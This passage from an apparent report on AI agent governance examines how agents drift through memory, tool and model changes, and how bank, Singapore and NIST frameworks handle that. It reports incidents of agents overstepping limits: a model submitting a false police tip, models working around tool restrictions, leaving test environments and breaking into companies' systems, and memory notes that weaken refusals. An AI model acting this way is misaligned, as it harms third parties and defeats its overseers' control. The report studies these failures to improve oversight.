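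The guidance also asked banks to analyse *overrides*, the cases where staff ignore or reverse a model's result. A high override rate is often a sign that the model needs revision. When a recruiter moves an applicant down the recruitment agent's list and explains why, the correction is evidence that the agent ranked badly, but it also goes into the agent's memory and changes later rankings. A falling override rate could therefore mean either that the agent has improved or that it has learned the recruiters' prejudices and gives them less to correct. Bank analysts could check a model's results against actual loan defaults, but an employer never finds out how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

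The change-control rules in the 2011 guidance also assume ordinary software. Under them, only approved people should be able to alter a model's code, and the bank should log every change. A bank could follow both rules for an agent and still let any loan officer change the agent's behaviour by typing a comment.

### What the 2026 revision leaves out

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain covered. Banks should use their general risk management to decide which controls are appropriate for the excluded systems.

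The definition of a model would probably exclude many agents even without the footnote. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the definition is narrower than before. It now covers complex quantitative methods that turn input data into "quantitative estimates", such as a predicted default rate. A booked appointment or a letter to a customer is not such an estimate.

Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle loan applications. The agent collects documents, runs a conventional credit-scoring model and writes a recommendation. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. If the agent misreads an applicant's income, the validated model will correctly calculate a score from the wrong figure. The bank could detect this by checking the model's inputs, but the guidance would not lead it to validate the agent.

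The revision is also more flexible for the models it does cover. It sets no annual minimum for reviews, and their timing depends on factors such as the model's purpose and how often it changes. Validation still generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it if the bank considers controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

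Some parts of the guidance would suit agents well. Under the guidance, banks should consider how models interact and whether several of them rely on the same data or assumptions, the kind of check that CERRE's hospital needed. They should also validate and monitor models they buy, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. For a bank's agent, this would mean retesting it when the developer of its language model changed the model. The exclusion therefore seems odd, as agents need such checks at least as much as credit models do. The likely justification is that validation methods designed for numerical estimates do not transfer easily to a system that writes text and takes actions.

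The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, took a broader approach. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It counts methods with qualitative outputs as models, and the original text does not exclude generative or agentic AI, so the loan agent could fall within scope because it produces a written recommendation. The bank would then need to include the agent in its inventory, have independent staff validate it, monitor its performance and revalidate it periodically. A senior manager would be responsible for the whole arrangement. The PRA's approach avoids the gap in the US guidance, but the bank still has to work out what it means to validate an agent.

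### New questions from US bank examiners

In its bulletin on the revised guidance, the OCC (2026) said the US agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents. By June, examiners had begun to ask about AI during routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

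The OCC filled more of the gap on 4 November, when it announced a framework for its own examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence. It says the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance covers other systems.

The framework bases the level of control on what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it, more than on its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. By the same reasoning, the loan agent would need stronger controls if it could approve loans than if it only wrote recommendations, even if it used the same language model.

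Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what examiners may look for. Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may document:

- what the agent is and is not meant to do;
- who or what may start it;
- which data and systems it may access, and which actions it could take;
- when a person must review its work or suspend it.

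This list describes a running configuration much more closely than a conventional model inventory does. It does not expressly include the agent's memory, although the section on data governance mentions feedback, logs and other data generated during use. A bank that took this seriously could record what the loan agent had stored and when.

The framework also distinguishes a person who approves each result before the bank uses it from one who watches the system and can intervene. Oversight of the second kind works only if the person has a practical chance to step in. Monitoring may include real-time observation and should cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. For the loan agent, an alert when it tries to send one customer's documents to another would be more informative than an average processing time.

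Morrison Foerster points out that the framework does not create supervisory expectations or enforceable requirements, and most of its suggestions are things a bank "may" do. It could still influence banks, because they now know which questions an examiner might ask. The OCC expects to update the framework regularly.

### Guidance written for agents

Singapore launched its framework for agents in January 2026, building on a general AI framework from 2020. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, described it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as the first comprehensive guide in the world to help enterprises deploy agents responsibly. The framework covers every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including those that buy them from others, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.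 Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's risks in advance, make particular people accountable for it, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. According to a guide on the legal website Mondaq, the controls include logging the agent's planning and reasoning so that someone can check them, giving the agent only the access it needs, restricting its ability to write to databases, connecting it only to trusted servers, and isolating any code it runs. Organisations should also deploy the agent gradually and keep monitoring it.

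Users should also know which actions the agent may take and whom to contact when something goes wrong. The framework warns that staff may lose basic skills when agents take over entry-level work, and recommends that organisations help them keep these skills. Losing them affects oversight as well as careers, because a recruiter who has not read applications for two years is less likely to notice when an agent has ranked candidates badly.

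IMDA, the agency responsible for the framework, published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. According to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026), the revision incorporated feedback from more than 60 companies and added guidance on automation bias, managing agents' identities, controlling changes, and monitoring agents that interact with outside tools. The levels of review described earlier make the framework more specific about change than the other instruments here, but someone still has to identify a change before it can be reviewed. A recruiter's stored correction resembles a small edit to the instructions, and a company could reasonably decide not to review every such correction.

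NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative aims to let people adopt agents with confidence and to have agents work securely for users and with one another. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three areas of work: industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, community-maintained open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

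The early publications mostly asked for input. NIST requested information on securing agents by 9 March and comments on a concept paper about agent identity by 2 April, and it invited submissions for listening sessions on barriers to adopting AI. It has separately published a report on monitoring deployed AI systems. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part early, because the resulting standards could influence procurement requirements and supervision. A voluntary standard can become hard to avoid if, for example, a large bank writes it into every contract for an agent.

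### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | What it oversees | What triggers a review | Evidence from operation | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | Planned intervals, significant changes and regular audits | Monitoring records and event logs, with content the organisation chooses | No, unless a contract requires it |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Engineering processes for AI systems | The organisation's plans and the results of continuous validation | Validation and monitoring results | No, unless a contract requires it |
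| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | How an organisation manages AI risks | The organisation's own schedule and monitoring | Monitoring in use, in no set form | No |
| US model-risk guidance of 2011 | Each model and the bank's controls | At least yearly, and material changes | Outcomes, overrides and benchmarks | No; replaced in 2026 |
| US model-risk guidance of 2026 | Models other than generative and agentic AI | Depends on the model, its use and its changes | Outcomes and performance monitoring | No |
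| PRA statement SS1/23 | Each model, including those with qualitative outputs | Periodic revalidation and model changes | Performance monitoring | Supervisory expectation |
| OCC framework of November 2026 | A bank's individual uses of AI | Before deployment and after material changes | Suggested metrics, alerts and real-time observation | No |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Agents and the organisations that deploy them | Changes, with the level of review depending on risk | Logs and continuous monitoring | No, but other laws apply |
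| NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative | Agent security, identity and interoperability | None set at launch | None set at launch | No |

Most of these instruments rely on someone recognising a *material* or *significant* change, and leave it largely to the organisation to decide what counts. Joshi and colleagues describe how this fails in financial services. A company introduces an agent to support decisions, with a person confirming each action. Staff then gradually relax the confirmations and raise the limits until the agent has the authority of a high-risk system, although, according to an account they quote, no one decided to give it that authority. The company still governs the agent as a cautious pilot.

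A manager might first let the loan agent approve loans of up to $1,000 without confirmation, then $2,000, and after a year $20,000. Each increase could seem too small to need a new review. Unlike the recruitment agent's drift, these are deliberate changes to a setting. If the bank had recorded the original limit, as the OCC framework suggests for permitted actions, an auditor could easily compare it with the current one and ask who had approved the increase.

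## How an agent changes without a new release

Most of an agent's running configuration is harder to audit than the loan agent's approval limit because several companies and many users can change it, often without telling one another.

### The running configuration at a given moment

At time *t*, the running configuration is

*C*<sub>t</sub> = (*M*<sub>t</sub>, *I*<sub>t</sub>, *T*<sub>t</sub>, *S*<sub>t</sub>, *P*<sub>t</sub>)

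where *M* is the model, *I* the instructions, *T* the tools, *S* the stored memory and *P* the permissions. The environment, *E*<sub>t</sub>, is a separate input. For the recruitment agent, it includes the applications that arrive, the records in the candidate database and whatever recruiters type. The agent's next action is a random draw, with probabilities that depend on both:

*a*<sub>t</sub> ~ π(*C*<sub>t</sub>, *E*<sub>t</sub>)

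The action and the environment can then change the configuration:

*C*<sub>t+1</sub> = *U*(*C*<sub>t</sub>, *E*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>)

For example, when a recruiter corrects a ranking, the correction arrives as part of *E* and the harness saves it, which changes *S* for the next application. People can also change the configuration from outside this loop, such as when the provider edits the instructions.

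*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model, memory, tools and workflow, with a function that updates them after each task. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) adds that overseers only ever see part of an agent's state, through logs, visible text and behaviour. Oversight becomes difficult when the full state changes faster than that partial view does.

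The tuple above leaves out the harness because the harness is usually ordinary software with a version number. If an agent can rewrite its own harness, the tuple needs to include it.

| Part | How it changes | Who changes it | Typical speed | What the agent's provider can see | Undoing the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Replacement, further training or compression | The company that hosts it | Weeks to months | Only what the host announces | Possible while the host keeps the old model |
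| Instructions | Edits to the text | The provider, the deployer or the agent | Minutes to months | The exact wording, if it keeps a history | Easy, but memories formed under the old text remain |
| Tools | New code, descriptions or addresses | Often third parties | Days to months | Published versions, but not always new behaviour | Possible if the old version still runs |
| Memory | New, merged or deleted entries | Users, the model and the harness | Minutes | The entries, if the deployer gives access, but not their effect | Possible from a saved copy, with the loss of later useful entries |
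| Learned skills | Saved procedures or code that worked before | The agent | After each task | The text or code, if the agent logs it | Deletion may leave other skills that build on it |
| Permissions | New access rights, old credentials, delegation | Administrators, or an agent that delegates | Days to months | Often little, because the deployer controls access | Revocation stops future actions only |

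Learned skills have their own row in the table, but each is classed as part of *S* if it is a written procedure that the harness puts into the prompt, or *T* if it is code that the agent can run.

Tallam combines several of these properties into a rough score for how difficult a layer is to govern:

*g* = *μc*(1 − *r*) / (*o* + ε)

Here *μ* is how often the layer changes, *c* how strongly it affects later behaviour, *r* how easily someone can reverse the change, and *o* how easily someone can observe it. The small number ε prevents division by zero. Tallam gives an agent's written description of itself a score of 0.02 and its memory a score of 0.61, although the description changes more often in the example. A reviewer can read an edited description and restore the old one, but the effect of a memory is harder to see or remove. Tallam chose the input values by hand, so the scores illustrate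 the argument rather than measure real agents.

### Models and tools that other companies change

The provider of the recruitment agent rents its model, so it has no model file to hash. It sends requests to an *endpoint*, an address where another company runs the model, and relies on the model's name to identify it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 endpoints from ten companies over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints (about 15%).

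The true number could be higher or lower, because the researchers had no list of actual changes to compare with and ignored small shifts to avoid false alarms. Two of the hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, would not share details, although Nebius AI said that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose parameters anyone can download. A downloaded copy stays the same, but a customer who rents such a model gets whatever version the host runs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, compression and hidden changes to the system prompt among the possibilities. A hidden prompt change would give the recruitment agent instructions that its own provider had never read.

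Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governable Individuals*, make the same point about robots that run on hosted models. Suppliers retire and update models on their own schedules, so they can replace the model behind a stable name without breaking any promise. Qin, Luan and colleagues know of no documented robotics incident with this cause, and they have an interest in the problem because they have developed a competing way to identify robots. But their argument doesn't depend on an incident, because an unchanged name doesn't show that the model is unchanged, even if every replacement is an improvement.

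Other companies often control an agent's tools as well. Many agents reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Anyone can publish an *MCP server*, a program that offers tools to agents, in a public registry. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or addresses between versions. In 40.6%, at least one change altered the meaning or destination while the identifiers stayed the same, and 4.2% moved to a different host under the same name.

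Many of these changes were probably harmless, since even a reworded description counts as a silent change, and Kraishan expects that most of the moves to new hosts were routine. But a new description can still affect an agent, because the model uses it to choose which tool to call. If the owner of the interview calendar rewrites its description, they have in effect edited the recruitment agent's prompt.

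The registry doesn't keep versions of the tool definitions themselves, so the census could not detect tools that had begun to work differently. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed the registry for 89 days, has the same limitation. *ProbeID* (2026) partly addresses it with a much smaller test that sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. The responses of seven tools drifted while every server's recorded version stayed the same, so an assessor who checked only the version numbers would have missed the drift.

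Other tools change openly or disappear. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that, by the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools it examined and deprecated another 22.1%. The share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. For the recruitment agent, a broken tool could be as serious as an altered one. If the search for earlier applications fails, the agent might stop and report the problem, or it might rank the applicant without that information.

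### Permissions, skills and agents that edit themselves

Permissions can change without anyone editing the agent. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stored credential can give access long after the user meant that access to end. An agent can also pass authority to a sub-agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that a sub-agent may have its own prompt, memory and credentials. If the recruitment agent starts a sub-agent to check references, an inspector who looks only at the main agent's permissions may miss what the sub-agent can do.

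A permission can also become more powerful while its wording stays the same. The recruitment agent has write access to the calendar, which may be safe if the calendar tool can only book interviews. If the tool's owner adds a function that emails everyone invited, the same permission also lets the agent message applicants. Qin and colleagues describe a similar problem with new skills, where an organisation grants authority based on what the agent can do at the time and nobody reconsiders it when the agent learns to do more.

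One example is ASPIRE, an NVIDIA system that writes robot skills from records of its own attempts and keeps those that pass tests. Its success rate on long tasks it had not seen before rose from 4% to 31% without human help. Gains this large explain why developers build such systems. But a skill that passes its tests may still be unsafe in situations the tests did not cover. When Shao and colleagues tested agents that create and reuse their own tools, the tools had potential vulnerabilities in more than 76% of cases. Agents that looked for tools on the internet failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time.

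Some agents can change more fundamental parts of themselves. Aineko, the agent that Tallam's work started from, can edit the files describing its own character. Other systems search for a better workflow by rewriting the code that defines it, or retrain their own model. Shao and colleagues compared several models before and after training on data the models had generated themselves, and all became less safe. One agent that operates a computer refused harmful requests before it trained itself and carried them out afterwards. These were research systems, and the recruitment agent cannot retrain its model. But the results show that an agent can lose a safeguard while learning to do its tasks better.

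### Telling configuration, environment and chance apart

Suppose the recruitment agent shortlists 30% of applicants in March and 25% in September. Recruiters' corrections may have changed its memory, which is a change of configuration. The employer may have advertised on a different website and attracted weaker applicants, which is a change of environment. Or the difference may be due to chance, since a borderline applicant can pass on one run and fail on the next.

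A tester can separate these causes by holding some of them constant. Giving the March applications to a copy of the September agent removes the difference in applicants, and running each application several times averages out some of the chance variation. The tester must also hold the tools' outputs constant, because the candidate database will have new records by September.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effects of a changing environment can easily be mistaken for the effects of an agent's growing memory. In one experiment, an agent with memory processed 1,867 emails from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its safety violations accumulated over time, but so did those of an agent with no memory, because the emails became more numerous and sensitive as the company approached collapse.

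It is sometimes hard to say where the configuration ends. In the *ProbeID* test, an eighth tool began to give different answers about which folders it could access, although its server had not changed. The cause was a change on the computer running the test. Similarly, if the recruitment agent's database search returns different people, the database's owner may have added records (a change in *E*) or altered the search method (a change in *T*). The agent's provider sees only a different answer to the same query.

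### Undoing a visible change

Reversing a bad change may not restore an agent's earlier behaviour if other parts of the agent have changed in the meantime. Tallam tested this with an agent that had an editable description of itself. The edit replaced instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty with instructions to be concise and decisive. In one phase, the agent also built up memories from users who repeatedly asked for quick answers with few caveats.

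The agent then gave advice on five difficult situations, such as a suspicious payment and a rushed software fix. A second language model scored how strongly each answer showed the decisive style, from 1 to 7:

| Description | Memory | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Requests for speed | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Requests for speed | 5.4 |

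Restoring the description removed only part of the change. Tallam calculates the share that remained as

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The agent's memories may explain this result. One user had asked it to remember that speed matters more than completeness, and nobody deleted the memories. Tallam did not test an agent that kept the original description throughout while receiving the same requests, so the experiment cannot show that the temporary edit had a lasting effect. It does show that restoring one part of the configuration can leave another part producing much the same behaviour. The evidence is limited, because the experiment used only five tasks, one family of models and an AI judge.

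Tallam's second experiment tested two small models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on ten tasks. Tallam ran each combination of task, model and condition three times, which produced 240 answers. This time the memory consisted of 50 neutral technical questions and answers, and the experiment used no AI judge. Tallam measured how far each answer's meaning was from that of the corresponding original answer. The average ratio was 0.78 for OpenAI's model and 0.80 for Anthropic's, which at first look like strong confirmation.

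However, the underlying distances for OpenAI's model were almost the same in both conditions. Editing the description without adding any memory moved the answers by 0.153, and restoring the description while keeping the memory left them 0.149 away. Tallam accepts that this experiment cannot separate a lasting effect of memory from models' general tendency to answer differently whenever the prompt changes. Tallam also compared each original answer with itself, and so assumed that ordinary variation was zero instead of measuring it. A planned follow-up with 2,700 answers includes irrelevant text of the same length as the memory, which should help separate the two explanations.

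The first experiment is closer to what could happen with the recruitment agent. Suppose the employer adds an instruction to prefer continuous employment, notices the effect after a month and deletes it. By then, the agent may have written notes about successful shortlists in which nobody had a career break. The instructions would again match the assessed baseline, but the notes would still influence the rankings. A full reversal requires a saved copy of the memory and a way to trace what the agent later derived from it. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and other stored state, and they call rollback the rarest capability.

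### Agents that become less safe through memory

To separate the effects of memory from those of changes in the environment, Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved copies of an agent's memory at different points and gave each copy the same test requests, without adding the tests to the memory. They also ran each request on an agent with no memory. They counted an unsafe answer as a violation only if the agent without memory answered safely and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item.

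The main tests used eight memory designs and about 4,000 simulated interactions for each of two settings, a medical office and a university registrar. Violations generally increased as the memory grew. Designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while one that favoured recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. The increase largely remained when the researchers shuffled the interactions, so the amount and content of the memory seemed to matter more than the order.

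In one of their examples, an agent processed two emails about severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 to different employees, and stored a summary that gave this range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. Both emails were correct, and the summary fairly described the two payments, but the agent created the problem by applying the summary to someone else.

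The researchers also gave 20 developer tasks to agents that operate inside a user's own computer, with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated memory (a token is a word or part of a word). Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the unsafe behaviour. But the percentages in these experiments do not estimate how often deployed agents fail. For the office tests, the researchers chose requests that had caused at least one violation in a trial run. A random set of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

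Even a single memory can have a large effect. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it, in one of six phrasings, to stop asking. The agent wrote a note about this, and the researchers loaded the note into a new session with a much more serious task, such as a payment to an unverified account.

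Without notes, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of these simulated tasks. With notes, the rates rose to between 66% and 81% for Sonnet and between 35% and 58% for Opus, depending on the type of task. Part of the problem was that the agents' notes went beyond what the user had said. A model that compared 599 notes with the original instructions rated 93% of the notes as broader. But better note-taking would not be enough, because agents given the original conversation instead of a note also acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases.

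The same paper reports effects on judgement, which is closer to the recruitment agent's work. When a user had described being harmed by uncritical feedback, Opus 4.7 later found flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. A recruiter who complains about one bad hire might similarly make the agent too harsh on everyone. Most of the tested models came from one company, and the researchers designed the high-stakes scenarios to reveal problems, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary use. Still, the comparison with and without memory is good evidence that the notes caused it.

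Shao and colleagues found that memory can also weaken refusals. They let a coding agent built on the Qwen3-Coder-480B model collect strategies over three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, then asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. These figures come from one agent on one benchmark. In a test of seven models on 40 hand-written cases, leading models often repeated actions that had earned good feedback before, even when this harmed the customer or the company. For example, one service agent offered refunds that nobody had requested.

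*MemEvoBench* (2026) studies a slower version of this, in which biased feedback adds many similar memories and small biases become systematic errors. The recruiters' corrections about career breaks would work in much the same way.

### Agents that become less useful

More experience can also make agents worse at their work. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) examines agents that repeatedly condense past attempts into written lessons. Across several simulated environments, including household tasks and online shopping, the agents improved briefly or levelled off, and then got worse. Some ended up doing worse than the same agent with no memory. One reason was that they drew general lessons from experiences that only looked similar.

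*Hippo* (2026) reports a similar decline with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two existing memory methods helped at first but eventually did worse than no memory, both on the first 50 tasks and on 50 tasks the agent had not seen. The number of stored entries kept growing during the decline, so it is a poor measure of how much an agent has learned. The paper's own method stayed above the no-memory baseline, which suggests that a better memory design can prevent at least some of the decline, although the method's developers ran that comparison themselves.

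Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a single measure of such changes, the Agent Stability Index. It combines twelve components in four groups:

- consistency of responses, with a weight of 0.30;
- patterns of tool use, with a weight of 0.25;
- coordination between agents, with a weight of 0.25;
- behavioural boundaries, including new kinds of error and how often people have to intervene, with a weight of 0.20.

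Each component ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The first 20 interactions provide the baseline, and Rath's method signals drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

Rath reports that detectable drift (an index below 0.85) began after a median of 73 interactions. Drifting systems had a success rate of 50.6%, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. Rath presents these figures as projections from 847 simulated workflows, so they depend on the simulation's assumptions and don't show how quickly real agents drift. Long-term memory made the simulated agents more stable, but Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that memory increased violations when they ran actual models.

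The index could also miss a serious problem. Each component in the first group contributes at most 0.10, so if one of them fell from 1 to 0 while the other eleven stayed at 1, the index would still be 0.90. A stable agent can still perform badly. If the recruitment agent had ranked applicants with career breaks too low from its first day, it could keep doing so and score close to 1.

### Counting a year of changes

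Suppose the recruitment agent has 12 tools that their owners update monthly, a model that its host replaces every quarter, and a memory that receives 300 new entries a day. These are invented figures, but they show how unevenly the changes are distributed:

| Part | Calculation | Changes a year for one employer | Changes a year for 200 employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 12 × 12 | 144 | 144 |
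| Model | 1 × 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Memory | 300 × 365 | 109,500 | 21.9 million |

The last column assumes that all employers share the same tools and model but have separate memories.

If the provider treated every change as a new version, one employer's agent would go through about 300 versions a day. At one hour per review, the provider would need roughly 60 full-time reviewers for that employer alone. By the time a reviewer finished checking one version, the agent would have changed several more times.

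Automated tests would be cheaper, but they could not reliably detect the effect of one small entry. Suppose each correction again lowers the shortlisting rate for applicants with career breaks by a tenth of a percentage point, starting from 30%. A tester using separate samples would need about 1.7 million applications per version to distinguish 30% from 29.9% at the usual threshold of two standard errors. After 50 corrections the rate would be 25%, and fewer than 700 applications per version would be enough to detect the combined drop.

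The provider could give new version numbers only to tool and model changes. There are 148 of these a year, about three a week, and a small team could test each one before use if the owners announced them in advance. But more than 99.8% of changes, including all those that recruiters make, would then not get a new version number.

Most memory entries are trivial, such as a note that a manager prefers interviews on Tuesdays, but reading them is not a reliable way to tell which are dangerous. Liang and colleagues found that how broadly a note was worded did not consistently predict how unsafely the agent behaved. Each permission note in their study came from a single session. If a recruiter clearing out old interview reminders tells the agent to stop asking before it sends things, the agent may later send rejection letters without asking.

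## Why runtime controls lag behind the duties

If the recruitment agent tried to send rejection letters without asking, a runtime control could hold them until a recruiter had reviewed them. The AI Act's duties on logging, human oversight and monitoring depend on controls of this kind. Most of those duties do not apply until December 2027, so a provider without such controls is not yet in breach. But businesses already use agents widely, and most agent developers publish little about how to monitor or stop their agents.

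### How far behind the controls are

In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked people who build, buy and test AI systems what makes it hard to monitor those systems in use. It held three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and by staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sorted the results into six kinds of monitoring, which would raise these questions for the recruitment agent:

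| Kind of monitoring | Question for the recruitment agent | Some of the difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still rank applicants as well as it did at approval? | Setting baselines, detecting drift, finding reliable correct answers |
| Operational | Do its servers and tools keep working? | Logs scattered across several systems |
| Human factors | Do recruiters understand its rankings and question them? | Little research on how users and AI systems influence each other |
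| Security | Can an applicant manipulate it? | Detecting a model that behaves differently when someone is watching |
| Compliance | Does it follow the law and the employer's policies? | Complicated rules that keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it disadvantage a group across many employers? | No settled measures, and incident reports that miss widespread harm |

Rao and colleagues found broad agreement that companies need to monitor AI systems after deployment, but best practices, tested methods and even a common vocabulary were still at an early stage. Compliance took up a fairly small share of both the workshops and the literature, although it is the kind of monitoring regulators most obviously need. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshops than of the literature, which may mean practitioners are meeting problems researchers have hardly studied.

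The workshops took place in April and May 2025, and some tools have improved since. The findings come from notes of what participants said, so they can't show how many companies monitor their systems. The NIST project was about measuring AI systems, whereas a runtime control may also have to stop one.

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public documentation for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used general-purpose agents, with a cut-off date of 31 December 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, which makes 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no information for 135 of these entries (56%).

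| What the documentation showed | Number of agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No way to stop it, although it runs autonomously | 4 |
| A detailed record of actions, with the model's visible reasoning | 10 |
| No monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| Isolation of the agent from other systems | 9 |
| No safeguards against harmful actions | 9 |
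| No results from the company's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |

On some business platforms, the customer can only stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. An employer that wanted to halt one faulty recruitment agent would also have to halt the agents that pay invoices and answer customers.

The researchers did not test the agents, so a company may have controls that it does not describe. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies made substantive comments. An undocumented control is still a problem for an employer that uses the agent, because it cannot write the control into its procedures or train anyone to use it. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had already found in *The AI Agent Index* that developers said plenty about what their agents could do and little about safety. The two editions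 of the index chose agents by different criteria, so comparing them does not show whether disclosure has improved.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. It reports that the models exploited a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data and got around limits in one of their own tools. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

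One case began on 18 July with an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model filled in the form as if it were a witness and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website did not contain a description of the killer.

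Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A person would probably have understood that a made-up witness statement was not allowed. A technical block on submitting forms would not have depended on the model understanding this.

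The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. So the spam label, which had nothing to do with Anthropic, kept the tip from investigators.

The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. By those dates, the tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic took another nine to report it. A reporting deadline would have made little difference, since nine days is within, for example, the AI Act's general 15-day limit for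 serious incidents.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", where Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence does not explain the false tip well, since nothing was blocking the model. As far as Anthropic's account shows, the tip did not involve drift or a stored memory either. An agent that has not changed since its assessment can still do something its assessors never considered.

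Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these" (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This control is effective, but a provider could hardly use it for an agent whose job is to work on the web.

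Other developers had more serious incidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a security test. Anthropic reported four cases of unauthorised access by its models, which were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards as part of the tests. These incidents raise doubts about detection, because a developer has the full logs of its own tests and should find problems more easily than an employer would. Because they arose in testing, they do not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

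### No accepted way to measure behaviour

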